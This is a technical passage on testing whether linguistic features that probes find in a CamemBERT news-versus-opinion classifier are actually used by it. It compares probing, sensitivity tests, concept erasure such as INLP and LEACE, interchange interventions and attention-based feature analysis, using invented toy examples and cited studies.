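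The choice of label matters. The next table compares three invented embeddings of the 100 articles, with all values in bits. In the third, a cruder classifier labels an article as opinion whenever it contains a pronoun, and is right 80% of the time.

| The embedding contains | Ordinary probe | Gain over the true genre | Gain over the predicted label | Does the head use pronouns? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
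| Genre only | 0.28 | 0 | 0 | It has no separate information about them |
| Genre and pronouns, but the head uses only genre | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.72 | No |
| Pronouns only | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0 | Yes |

Conditioning on the true genre identifies the embedding that contains only the genre, but it gives the same 0.72 bits whether the head uses the pronouns or ignores them, so it cannot repair the argument. Conditioning on the predicted label is worse, because when pronouns alone decide the label, the label already reveals everything about them. The gain then falls to zero for the one feature the classifier relies on.

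Using the newspaper's own labels helps little when the classifier is accurate, because they hardly differ from its predictions. CamemBERT is right about 96% of the time, so the two kinds of label disagree on only about 40 of the 1,000 test articles, too few to tell the cases apart with much confidence. A small gain is also ambiguous, because the embedding may represent *how strongly* an article resembles opinion, and the most strident columns may simply contain more pronouns. Adding the class score to the known information would remove this effect, but it would again penalise features that helped to produce the score.

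### Models encode what their task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) tested in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* whether a trained model keeps only what it needs, in which case the examples above would be artificial. The task was natural language inference, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. They built training sets in which a grammatical property, such as tense, had the same value throughout. If every training sentence is in the past tense, tense cannot help to distinguish the answers, so the model does not need to represent it for the task.

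Probes could still decode such properties from the trained models. Much of this information came from the pre-trained word vectors, so it was present before training on the task. Probes also detected a property well above chance in artificial tasks where it varied at random. High probing accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the task requires a feature, let alone that the model uses it to classify a particular text.

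CamemBERT starts with far more linguistic information than a set of word vectors. Merchant and colleagues found that fine-tuning is a conservative process, which suggests that much of this information remains. The encoder that Bogaert and colleagues fine-tuned on film reviews and then reused for news and opinion also supports this. Covering 95% of the variance in its embeddings of press articles took 37 directions, compared with one after fine-tuning on genre. Many differences between press articles evidently survived training on a two-way choice between good and bad films.

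Frozen models are an even clearer case because their encoder was never trained on genre labels, so the genre task cannot be the reason a feature is in the embedding. Everything specific to classifying news and opinion is in the head, which an ordinary probe does not examine.

### What a probe adds to counting the feature

A word search always identifies first-person pronouns correctly, while the hypothetical probe gets 12% of articles wrong. If the aim is to tell the editor that the column contains these pronouns and that columns usually do, the search is better and takes less computation.

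The probe can provide some information about the model, because a shallow head would probably struggle to use a feature that the probe cannot find in the embedding. A researcher might therefore remove such features from a list made by counting features in the text. This is likely to remove very few of them. When most features are at least partly decodable, as they were in Miaschi and colleagues' tests on BERT, the list of decodable features is much like the full list.

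Word counts cannot explain why, in Bogaert and colleagues' comparison with human readers, 43 equivalent models labelled an excerpt as opinion and 57 labelled it as news, because the counts are the same for every model. The embeddings differ between models, and it would be interesting if probes found evaluative adjectives mainly in the embeddings of the 43 and quotation mainly in those of the 57.

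This pattern would also be easy to misread, because a probe that had learned to infer adjectives from the class would predict more adjectives whenever the model chose "opinion", even if the probe detected none in the text. The researcher would first have to show that each probe predicts its feature better than the true genre alone does. Even then, the researcher would know only that the features and the labels vary together across models.

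Probes seem more useful for features such as irony, which no word search can find. A probe trained on annotated articles could estimate irony in new ones and save the annotators some work. But this only uses CamemBERT to measure the texts. As with pronouns, it doesn't show whether irony affected the genre label.

### What "non-exhaustive" excuses

A good answer to the negation example is that a list of probed features gives only some of the grounds for a decision. If the list names three features that influenced the decision and omits a fourth that disappeared in an earlier layer, it is still correct about those three. Bogaert and colleagues conclude that their relevance maps, too, give "relevant yet partial information about a model's reasoning", so being partial does not count against linguistic features in particular.

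Calling an explanation "non-exhaustive" does not justify including features that the head ignores. If a decision has ten grounds and a list names four of them, "non-exhaustive" is a fair description. If the list also names six features that made no difference to the decision, more than half of its entries are wrong.

Large enough omissions can also mislead. The early version of the RTBF corpus contained opinion articles that broke off in mid-sentence. If a classifier relied almost entirely on these truncated endings and very slightly on connectives such as *bref*, an explanation that named only the connectives would be true but would badly mislead an editor about how the classifier works. A partial explanation should therefore indicate roughly how much it leaves out.

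### Measuring coverage

One possible measure is the share of the variation in the class score that the listed features predict. The researcher records each article's features and its score s, which is the opinion score minus the news score. A linear regression fitted on one set of articles then gives predicted scores ŝ for another set, and the coverage is

R² = 1 − Σ(s − ŝ)² / Σ(s − s̄)²

where s̄ is the average score. An R² of 0.60 means that the features predict 60% of the variance, and the remaining 40% is what the list fails to account for. The measure is easy to compute and gives the reader a single number.

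Unfortunately, it favors any feature that is correlated with genre. The table again uses the head that depends only on h₁, so the score is 3 for opinion and −3 for news. The head uses none of the features, but each occurs in 80% of opinion articles and 20% of news articles, independently of the others within each genre.

| Predictors of the class score | R² |
|---|---|
| One feature, counted in the text | 0.36 |
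| Five such features | 0.74 |
| Ten such features | 0.85 |
| Output of a probe that detects only the genre | 1.00 |

Ten unused features "cover" 85% of the score because together they predict very well whether an article is a column. The last row is the most absurd, since the probe has learned nothing about pronouns, but coverage is complete because its output matches the class perfectly. Researchers who compute this measure should at least use the features as counted or annotated in the text, not the probes' outputs. They can also compute it within each genre, so that features get no credit for merely distinguishing the genres. But the measure then addresses why some columns score higher than others, and an editor usually wants to know why a particular article counts as a column at all.

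A geometric measure comes closer to what the head does. Lee and colleagues describe a method by Zhou and colleagues that takes the last layer's weights for a class and rebuilds them as a sum of concept directions, using only positive amounts of each. The amounts indicate how much each concept is involved in predicting the class, and the part of the weights that the sum does not reproduce could measure what the concepts leave out. CamemBERT's head has a tanh, so one would have to replace the fixed weights with the slope of the score at the article being explained. In the two-number example, the slope is (3, 0) and the probe's direction is (0, 1). These are at right angles, so the measure correctly shows that the probe's direction accounts for none of the slope.

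This result depends on the probe having found the right direction. If h₂ were a noisy record of the pronouns, a probe would also give some weight to h₁, because knowing the genre helps to predict the pronouns. The probe's direction would then tilt towards the slope, and the unused feature would seem to cover part of the decision. A long list of features can also cover part of the decision by chance. A hundred random directions in a space of 768 dimensions would capture on average 13% of the slope's squared length, so a coverage of 15% from a hundred features would be little better than chance.

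Neither measure can confirm that the listed features explain the decision. A low value is more useful than a high one because it indicates that the features, at least when simply added up, leave most of the score unexplained.

### From "contains" to "could have used"

With these corrections, the argument supports only the claim that the classification head could have used first-person pronouns when it labelled a column as opinion. The column's embedding contains information about these pronouns beyond what the genre indicates, a weighted sum is enough to extract it, and the pronouns are more common in articles that this classifier labels as opinion.

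Each part of the statement needs its own evidence. The probe must show a gain over the true genre on new articles, and its output for this column must be higher than the usual rate among opinion articles. If there is no gain, the pronouns should be removed from the list, although they may still have mattered in an earlier layer. If there is a gain but the output for this column is not above the usual rate, the statement can describe the classifier's embeddings in general but not this decision.

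A probe can identify features that the classifier could have used to make its decision, but even a highly accurate probe cannot show that the classifier used them. For pronouns, that would require changing the information about them in the embedding and checking whether the class score changes.

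## How to test whether the classifier uses a probed feature

Two simple heads are enough to compare the available tests. The first, from the two-number example, computes the class score as 3h₁ (h₁ is 1 for opinion and −1 for news) and ignores the pronouns recorded in h₂. The second computes 2h₁ + h₂, so it uses the pronouns. Both heads label the same 100 articles correctly, and both give a column with pronouns, (1, 1), a score of 3. A test of use should distinguish the two heads, but a probe cannot because the embeddings are the same.

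### Sensitivity of the class score

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors to test whether a concept that people understand matters to a classifier. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of asking whether the concept "woman" matters when a model recognises a doctor in a photograph. For pronouns, the weight vector of a linear probe, scaled to length 1, can serve as the concept activation vector v. The sensitivity of the class score s to the concept is

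S(h) = ∇s(h) · v

which is the rate at which the score changes as the embedding moves in the direction v. For a linear head, the gradient ∇s is just the head's weights, so S is a dot product and is the same for every article. With the pronoun direction (0, 1), the first head has a sensitivity of 3 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0 and the second has 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. Both results are correct.

The tanh in CamemBERT's head makes sensitivity depend on the article. Suppose the second head computed 3 tanh(2h₁ + h₂). For the column with pronouns, its sensitivity to h₂ would be only 0.03, because the tanh has almost levelled off. Based on that sensitivity, changing h₂ from 1 to −1 should lower the score by about 0.06, but the score would fall by 0.70, from 2.98 to 2.28. The estimate is wrong because sensitivity describes only very small changes, and adding or removing a pronoun is not a small change. The test is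 therefore least reliable for articles that the classifier labels with confidence.

For a global explanation, one can average the sensitivity over all articles that the model assigns to a class. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), a paper on how to attack such methods, describes a significance test that compares this average with the result for random examples. A significant result may still come from a direction that is tilted towards genre. For example, if one used the difference between the mean embeddings of articles with and without pronouns, v would be about (0.51, 0.86), and the head that ignores pronouns would have a sensitivity of 1.54.

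### Erasing a feature from the embedding

A more direct test is to remove the information and see what happens to the predictions. The simplest way to remove a direction v of length 1 is the projection

h′ = h − (h · v)v

which turns (1, 1) into (1, 0) when v is (0, 1). The first head's score stays at 3, and the second's falls from 3 to 2.

In a real embedding, one projection is often not enough, because a new probe can find the same feature in another direction. Ravfogel and colleagues' *Null It Out* (2020) therefore uses iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a probe, removes its direction, and repeats both steps on what is left until a new probe does no better than guessing the most common answer. For a yes/no feature, each round removes one dimension.

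In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test which linguistic properties BERT needs to predict words. They erased six properties, one at a time, from the last layer's word vectors and passed the edited vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer. BERT could see the original words in the input, so its accuracy before erasure was high, at about 94%. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions as INLP had.

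| Property | Probe accuracy (majority class) | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
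| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Probes could easily find where phrases start and end, but removing this information slightly improved word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal hurt word prediction (rank correlation of about 0.09 in magnitude, p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the phrase-boundary result shows that a property can be easy to decode and still be useless for the task at the layer tested. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

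The random control is essential for interpreting the result for grammatical relations. Removing them lowered accuracy by 87 points, but removing 738 random directions out of 768 lowered it by 82, so only about five points are specific to the property. The evidence is much stronger for coarse parts of speech, where removing the property lowered accuracy by 32 points and random removal lowered it by less than five.

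Elazar and colleagues also checked whether they had erased more than the intended property. They gave the correct labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained the output layer. For coarse parts of speech, accuracy returned to 97.3%, so the labels could make up for the loss. For grammatical relations, accuracy reached only 73.8%, which suggests that INLP had removed other information too.

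An average can also hide large differences between cases. When BERT predicted masked words, erasing coarse part-of-speech information reduced its accuracy on determiners from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. Similarly, first-person pronouns might decide the label of a few borderline columns and hardly affect the rest.

### Closed-form erasure

INLP deletes far more than necessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah et al., 2022) found that a single projection based on class means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed the other relations between word vectors less.

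In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues proved why means are enough. A linear classifier cannot do better than a constant guess if and only if the embeddings with and without the feature have the same mean. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, equalises the means with the smallest possible edit, measured by mean squared distance. For a yes/no feature the formula simplifies to

h′ = h − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c]

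where μ is the mean embedding, Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings, and c lists the covariance of each number in the embedding with the feature. There is no training loop, and the edit removes only one dimension.

In the example, c is (0.6, 1), because the pronouns are correlated with genre. The formula then gives h′ = (h₁ − 0.6h₂, 0).

| Articles | Number | Embedding | After LEACE | Score 3h₁, before and after | Score 2h₁ + h₂, before and after |
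|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion, with pronoun | 40 | (1, 1) | (0.4, 0) | 3 → 1.2 | 3 → 0.8 |
| Opinion, without | 10 | (1, −1) | (1.6, 0) | 3 → 4.8 | 1 → 3.2 |
| News, with pronoun | 10 | (−1, 1) | (−1.6, 0) | −3 → −4.8 | −1 → −3.2 |
| News, without | 40 | (−1, −1) | (−0.4, 0) | −3 → −1.2 | −3 → −0.8 |

The erasure works as intended, since h₁ now averages 0 both with and without pronouns. But it fails badly as a test of whether a head uses the pronouns. The first head does not use them, yet its score for a typical column falls from 3 to 1.2, because LEACE had to change h₁ to remove the information about pronouns that genre provides.

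LEACE is nevertheless a clear improvement on INLP. Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, erasing the property from one layer at a time. INLP removed 360 dimensions and LEACE removed 17. The effect on word prediction was largest at layer 6 with INLP, but with LEACE it was mild up to layer 8 and largest at layer 11. INLP's earlier peak was probably due to the other information it removed. They also erased parts of speech from every layer of larger text generators. LLaMA 7B's prediction loss was 0.69 bits per byte, and removing random directions left it there. Erasing parts of speech raised it to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with a cruder eraser that ignores correlations between the numbers in the embedding. The models evidently rely on parts of speech, but using only the cruder method would have led a researcher to overestimate how much.

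One of their experiments closely resembles a test on a frozen text classifier. They predicted people's professions from BERT's first-token vectors for short biographies. With the original classifier, erasing gender from the vectors lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between women and men in the rate of correct predictions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. After they refitted the classifier on the edited vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap returned to 0.158. A test of what a classifier uses must therefore keep the original head, because a retrained head can rely on substitutes for the missing information.

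### Correlated features and unfamiliar embeddings

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem in the two-number example is general. If a feature is associated with the class, an eraser that equalises its means over all texts must either destroy the linear signal for the class or leave the feature readable within the classes. The table shows the second outcome. Among the opinion articles, h₁ is now 0.4 with pronouns and 1.6 without, so a linear probe restricted to these articles would still detect pronouns correctly every time.

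He and colleagues solve this by equalising the means within each class. In the example, this replaces h₂ with its average for the genre, 0.6 for opinion and −0.6 for news, and leaves h₁ unchanged. The column's score stays at 3 for the head that ignores pronouns and falls to 2.6 for the one that uses them, as it should. They tested their version of LEACE only on images. In chest X-rays, where a tube's presence is strongly associated with the diagnosis, it recovered most of the diagnostic performance lost with ordinary LEACE and left a similar amount of information about the tube within each diagnosis.

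Erasing a feature within each genre avoids confusing it with genre, but not with other features. If columns with *je* also contain more evaluative adjectives than columns without it, the eraser will remove some information about adjectives too. Restoring the feature's correct labels after erasure, as Elazar and colleagues did, can reveal such losses but requires retraining part of the classifier.

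Another objection is that an edited embedding may be unlike any the head has received. No article in the example has an h₁ of 0.4, and a head's response to impossible input may be a poor guide to its response to real articles. The standard reply is that if unfamiliarity alone caused the damage, the random control, which removes random directions, should cause about as much, but for coarse parts of speech it clearly did not.

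This reply is weaker for a fine-tuned classifier. When one direction contains more than 95% of the variance, a random direction accounts on average for about 0.13%, so removing it changes almost nothing. Any direction slightly aligned with genre will then look important by comparison. A stricter control would shuffle the pronoun labels separately within opinion articles and within news articles, which keeps their association with genre but breaks any other link to the text. In the example, applying ordinary LEACE to these shuffled labels lowers the first head's score from 3 to 0. Erasing the real labels lowered it only to 1.2, so that drop is not evidence that the head used pronouns. The within-genre eraser correctly leaves the embeddings unchanged when given the shuffled labels.

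Finding no effect is not conclusive either, because these methods remove only the information a linear probe can detect. CamemBERT's head has a tanh layer that could still respond to information about the feature that is encoded nonlinearly.

### Exchanging values between matched texts

Erasure leaves an embedding with no clear value for the feature. An exchange gives it a value from a real text. Take a column with *je* as the base and a version of it without first-person pronouns as the source, and let a be the pronoun direction, with length 1. The edited embedding is

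h* = h_base + [(h_source · a) − (h_base · a)]a

With h_base = (1, 1), h_source = (1, −1) and a = (0, 1), the bracket is −1 − 1 = −2 and h* is (1, −1). The first head's score stays at 3, and the second's falls to 1.

Rocchetti and Ferrara describe a similar experiment on grammar. In "The cat that chased the dog is sleeping", researchers hide *is* and move the vector for *cat* towards the plural. If the model then gives *are* a higher probability than *is*, it was using grammatical number to choose the verb.

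The exchange avoids several of the problems with erasure. The new value occurs in a real embedding, and the two texts differ only in their pronouns, so topic and length do not confound the comparison. The combined embedding can still be unlike those the classifier was trained on, since the rest of it comes from another text, but this should be less of a problem when the texts are nearly the same. Choosing the right direction is still difficult.

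Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, compared seven ways of choosing it. They used 29 tasks made of matched English sentences, such as "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators", which call for *is* and *are*. The models were text generators from the Pythia family, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. After each exchange, Arora and colleagues measured how far the model had moved from the base text's continuation to the source text's, as a log odds-ratio:

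log [ p(*is*)/p(*are*) before × p(*are*)/p(*is*) after ]

If *is* has probability 0.8 and *are* 0.1 before the exchange, and 0.2 and 0.6 after it, the result is log(8 × 3) = 3.18. A value of 0 means the exchange had no effect.

The most elaborate method, distributed alignment search (DAS), starts from a random direction and adjusts it until exchanges produce the desired continuation as often as possible. DAS is the only method that uses the model's output to find the direction. To check how much this advantage contributes to DAS's results, Arora and colleagues adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, using arbitrary target words such as *dog* and *give* instead of *he* and *she*. Selectivity is again the real result minus the control result. The results below are for the model with one billion parameters.

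| Source of the direction | Effect of the exchange | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference between means | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| k-means clustering | 2.13 | 1.85 |
| Direction of greatest variance | 2.07 | 1.78 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.04 |

(Selectivity can exceed the effect because some exchanges move the control words in the wrong direction.)

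DAS had by far the largest effects, but probes were more selective than DAS in this model and in all the larger ones. DAS even found effects in a newly initialised model, which could not have learned any grammar. Judging by the first column alone would therefore undervalue probe directions.

A learned direction would be particularly uninformative for a classifier of news and opinion. If the head is linear and the direction is the head's own weight vector, scaled to length 1, an exchange always gives the base text the source text's score. A method like DAS could therefore succeed completely by finding this vector, which represents "opinion" rather than any linguistic feature.

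### Good predictors and good interventions

Linear discriminant analysis is designed to separate two groups as well as possible, yet exchanges along its direction had hardly more effect than random ones. Suppose, for example, that one number in the embedding is the sum of a pronoun signal and a topic signal, and a second number is the topic signal alone. Subtracting the second from the first gives the pronoun signal exactly, so the best probe has the direction (1, −1). Adding a pronoun to a text changes only the first number, so a head that adds the two numbers responds to pronouns. But moving the embedding along (1, −1) raises the first number and lowers the second by the same amount, so the score stays the same, and the intervention would make it look as if the head ignores pronouns.

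The difference between the means of matched texts avoids this error, because the topic cancels out and leaves the direction (1, 0). Without matched texts, the same calculation picks up genre, as it did in the sensitivity test. This may partly explain why researchers disagree about which direction to use. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, chose mean differences because earlier work had found them more closely tied to model outputs than logistic-regression probes. In CausalGym, however, linear probes did slightly better than mean differences. A cautious researcher would compute both directions and test them on pairs of texts not used to find them.

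Palit and colleagues also traced how such directions arise within a model. They studied Gemma-2-2B, a text generator, and replaced its feed-forward networks with many simpler components, each active on only a few inputs. For every prompt, they drew one graph of the components that led to the probe's score and another of those that led to the next word. They then switched off the components that appeared in only one graph, or in both.

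| Components switched off | Toxicity score | Next word changed | Sentiment score | Next word changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 28.3 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | −12.1 | 0% |
| Only in the next word's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 28.7 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 0.6 | 30% |

Removing more than half of the toxicity score never changed the next word. This is some evidence that a model can encode a concept without using it, but the setup made this result more likely, because the components in the second row were the ones that the graph had not linked to the next word. The last row shows that the two mechanisms overlap. Checking only whether the next word changes is also a coarse measure, and a head trained to classify toxicity might well use the components that the next word did not depend on.

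The graphs are perhaps more useful for checking what a probe responds to. The toxicity score depended heavily on two components in the first layer, one for insults about mental capacity and one for expletives and slurs. For sentiment, the most informative component was active in 87 of 100 prompts, with almost the same strength for positive and negative film reviews, so it seems to detect that a text is a film review. A classifier that uses the direction of a "sentiment" probe may therefore be relying partly on the text's domain.

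### Predicting the embedding from the features

One can also reverse the probe and predict the embedding from the features. *Beyond Decodability* does this with a linear regression and measures the share of the embeddings' variance that the features leave unexplained. The contribution of one feature is the increase in this share when the regression has to do without it:

contribution = (1 − R²) without the feature − (1 − R²) with all features

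This encoding probe puts all features on one scale and accounts for correlations between them. In wav2vec2, a speech model, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer, but the encoding probe showed that the sounds contributed more to the model's internal vectors than the speaker did. In BERT, vocabulary contributed more than syntax, although each explained something that the other did not. *Metric Learning Encoding Models* (2024) had already used an encoding approach to rank linguistic features by their dominance in BERT's layers.

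The ranking depends partly on how many numbers describe each feature. In wav2vec2, describing vocabulary with 25 numbers instead of 100 reduced its contribution to about 57% of the original. A long list of word properties will therefore tend to rank above a single yes/no feature such as the presence of *je*.

An encoding probe also cannot replace an intervention. In the example with two heads, the pronouns contribute 0.32 of the variance beyond genre for both heads, even though one head ignores them. A feature that accounts for only 1% of the variance in a fine-tuned embedding could still change the score substantially. Encoding probes work best for choosing candidate features and checking whether two correlated features are both worth testing.

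### When an explanation may name a feature

An explanation of one column should name first-person pronouns only if the exchange test lowers that column's opinion score. The researcher should find the pronoun direction using other articles, keep the original classification head, and replace the column's value along that direction with the value from a version without the pronouns. The score should drop more than it does when the test is run on control directions equally associated with genre, and the drop should appear in several equivalent models.

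Running the classifier on the rewritten column itself also helps. If rewriting lowers the score by 2 and the exchange lowers it by 1.5, the probed direction accounts for three quarters of the effect. If rewriting lowers the score but the exchange does not, the classifier responds to something the probe missed, perhaps a feature that disappeared in an earlier layer. The pronouns may then belong in the explanation, but the probe does not justify including them.

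Matched texts take a lot of work to write, and for irony or an article's overall structure they may be impossible to write. When they are unavailable, erasure within each genre is the best substitute, though it supports claims about the classifier's general behavior better than claims about a single article. Sensitivity takes little enough computation to screen hundreds of features, but it should not be enough on its own to add a feature to the list or remove one.

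A feature can pass the exchange test without determining the label. In the example, the second head's score falls from 3 to 1, but the classifier still labels the column "opinion". The editor should therefore be told that the pronouns counted towards "opinion" and that the classifier would have chosen the same label without them.

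## What words and features each reveal about the same classifier

Bogaert and colleagues printed a passage of about ninety words from the column on the Belgian budget twice, shaded once by its relevance for CamemBERT and once by its importance for a simpler classifier built on linguistic features. In the passage, the columnist calls the government's division unsurprising (*rien d'étonnant en fait...*) and the situation distressingly banal, traces these troubles back fifteen years, and complains of taxes and health cuts agreed late at night to have something to give the media and parliament. The simpler classifier also labels the article as opinion.

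### One column, two explanations

A relevance map of this passage might give 0.18 to *affligeante*, 0.11 to *banalité*, 0.09 to the ellipsis and 0.06 to *maux* ("ills"), with the remaining 0.56 spread thinly over the other words (these numbers are invented). An editor would see at once that the darkest words are the scornful ones, but not why *affligeante* is dark. It could matter because it is an evaluative adjective, because it is rare, or only in combination with *banalité*.

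The next table shows a possible list of probed features for the same passage. The second column describes the real text, and the other numbers are invented. The last column gives the result of the exchange test.

| Feature | In the passage | Probe's output | Usual rate in opinion articles | Change in the opinion score after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative adjective | *affligeante* | 0.95 | 0.70 | −1.1 |
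| Ellipsis | One | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.0 |
| Reported speech | None | 0.05 | 0.45 | −0.8 |
| First-person pronoun | None | 0.80 | 0.84 | Not tested |

The probe is wrong about first-person pronouns, since the passage has no *je* or *nous*. Its output is close to the usual rate for columns, which suggests that it was based on the genre. The ellipsis is easy to decode, but changing it doesn't change the classifier's score. The explanation therefore includes only two features, the evaluative adjective and the absence of reported speech. An attention map could not have shown the absence of reported speech, because it can only shade words that are in the passage.

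The list of features also loses information that the attention map keeps. A feature for evaluative adjectives does not count *banalité*, because it is a noun, although it expresses at least as much of the contempt as *affligeante*. A cruder feature, the share of adjectives, would count *affligeante* together with *belge*, *dernier* and the *bonne* in *une bonne partie* ("a good part"), which express no opinion.

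The attention map is better for an editor who wants to know where in the column to look, or which word to delete to see whether the label changes. The feature list is more useful for checking whether the classifier treats this column as it treats others, or whether the absence of something from the text affected the label.

| | Relevance map | List of probed features |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of explanation | A word or punctuation mark | A named property of the text |
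| Need for labelled data | None beyond the classifier's own | Texts labelled for every feature, by a program or by annotators |
| Reach | One text and one class | One probe covers all texts, with a separate output for each |
| Absent markers | Relevance goes to the words that are present | The list can name an absence |
| Main way of misleading | The reader supplies a reason for the dark words | A feature is in the embedding but the head ignores it |

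Both kinds of explanation can change with the training seed, so a single training run is not enough to rely on either. Each can also be used to check the other. If the exchange test indicates that evaluative adjectives raised the score, deleting *affligeante* should lower it. If the deletion has no effect, the probe's direction may represent something broader, such as a scornful tone that the rest of the passage still conveys.

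### From shaded words to named features

A relevance map of a single text can't show whether a pattern is typical of the classifier or specific to that text. Escouflaire, Bogaert and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Explanations*, therefore computed maps for 1,000 test articles, using a CamemBERT model fine-tuned on news and opinion. They ranked the words by relevance and also read maps closely using discourse analysis, the study of how texts are put together and how writers show their presence in them. In news articles, the model gave high relevance to signs of reported speech and words that place events in time. In opinion articles, it gave high relevance to expressive punctuation, evaluative adjectives and first-person pronouns.

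The word lists that Bogaert and colleagues published earlier show how to move from words to features. They computed maps of the RTBF test articles with ten equivalent models and averaged the relevance of every token that occurred at least ten times. They kept tokens that ranked in the top hundred for at least five models, then looked for patterns among the fifty highest-ranked in each class.

The news list contains all seven days of the week and well over a dozen verbs for reporting what someone said, such as *précise*, *indique*, *souligne* and *affirme*. A map of one dispatch might highlight only *jeudi* and *précise*, but across 1,000 dispatches and columns, enough such words appear that they can reasonably be grouped as time markers and quoting verbs. The opinion list includes *bref*, *certes* ("admittedly"), *imaginez*, *désastre*, *pire* ("worse") and the exclamation mark.

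However, the analyst chooses the categories. Bogaert and colleagues set aside a few words, such as *parking* and *flamandes* ("Flemish"), as probable accidents of the dataset. But the opinion list also contains *chômeurs*, *chômage*, *pension*, *retraite*, *impôt*, *monétaire* and *immobilier*, which concern work, money and property. These words suggest that the classifier still relied partly on topic, despite the effort to match the subjects of the two classes. A linguist looking for signs of subjectivity can easily overlook them.

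Escouflaire and colleagues argue that linguistic expertise makes explanations more nuanced and easier to read, and their treatment of punctuation supports this. A reader who sees a dark punctuation mark on a map may dismiss it as noise, while a discourse analyst can recognise a convention of structure or style, which makes the explanation more plausible. But the maps score *lundi* and *jeudi* separately, so they don't show whether the classifier treats both words as time markers. One could test this by training a probe for time markers on articles that mention only some days of the week and trying it on articles that mention the others. If the probe succeeded, an exchange test could show whether the head uses the feature. Researchers can therefore use maps to find features they might not have thought of, and probes and interventions to rule out the wrong ones.

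### Linking attention to word features

In *Paying attention to the words*, Wilkens, Watrin and François (2024) calculate the links between words and features instead of finding them by reading. They fine-tuned CamemBERT to grade texts for learners of French, using 2,734 textbook texts at five levels from beginner to advanced. The model chose the right level 57% of the time. Wilkens and colleagues turned to attention because, as they note, probes do not reveal whether a model uses a feature in a given prediction.

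For each of the twelve attention heads in the last layer, the attention-map method selects the words whose attention weight exceeds the highest weight on any punctuation mark or special token. It then looks up 19 properties of the selected words, such as their concreteness, their frequency, and the level at which learners usually meet them, and correlates the average of each property with the level the model predicted. The method links a property to a head if this correlation is stronger for the selected words than for the rest.

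Selecting words by attention strengthened almost all the correlations, and ten of the twelve heads ended up with at least one property. Wilkens and colleagues conclude that attention filters out words that aren't needed for the prediction. The table gives some of the correlations.

| Property | All words | Words selected by attention |
|---|---|---|
| Concreteness | −0.34 | −0.39 |
| Share of beginner-level words (A1) | −0.73 | 0.41 |
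| Share of advanced words (C1) | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Share of the 1,000 commonest words | −0.45 | 0.47 |
| Share of words ranked 4,001 to 5,000 | 0.16 | 0.53 |

Wilkens and colleagues compare only the sizes of the correlations, but two of those in the table also change sign. Beginner-level words correlate with easy texts, as expected, but with difficult ones once attention is used to select the words. After this selection, all eight frequency bands the study tested, from the most common words to much rarer ones, correlate positively with difficulty. The cause may be something other than vocabulary, most obviously text length, since the advanced texts average about 350 words and the beginners' texts about 105.

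The links to particular heads also depend heavily on the threshold used. The method finds 67 links if any increase in correlation counts, 35 if the increase must reach 0.02, and none if it must reach 0.14. The links are based on raw attention weights, and a large weight may not mean a large effect on the output.

A side experiment gives a better idea of how much such features could explain. Wilkens and colleagues trained a random forest, another kind of classifier, to predict CamemBERT's own labels from word features alone. Its predictions matched CamemBERT's for 51% of texts, whether it had all the words or only the selected ones. This is well above chance for five levels, but these features would still leave much of the model's behaviour unexplained.

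### Features in correct and incorrect decisions

Probing studies of other classifiers give some idea of what a feature list for news and opinion could achieve. Miaschi and colleagues come closest to asking whether the features a classifier encodes affect its decisions. They fine-tuned BERT on ten tasks, each distinguishing English sentences by Italian learners from those by learners with one other native language. Accuracy ranged from 70% for Spanish to 86% for Korean, so related languages were harder to separate.

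The models for related languages also lost the most linguistic information in training. For third-person singular verbs in the present tense, the correlation between predicted and true values in the final layer fell by 0.17 in the Spanish model and by only 0.05 in the Hindi one. Information about verb tense declined in all ten models. Miaschi and colleagues suggest that this is because learners of every background answered the same essay questions and so used similar tenses, which made tense useless for the task.

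Miaschi and colleagues then separately probed the sentences that each model had classified correctly and those it had misclassified. Probe accuracy differed significantly between the two groups for well over half of the 68 features, and for most of those features the errors were smaller in the correctly classified sentences. The researchers conclude that the more readable linguistic information BERT stores about a sentence, the more likely it is to classify the sentence correctly.

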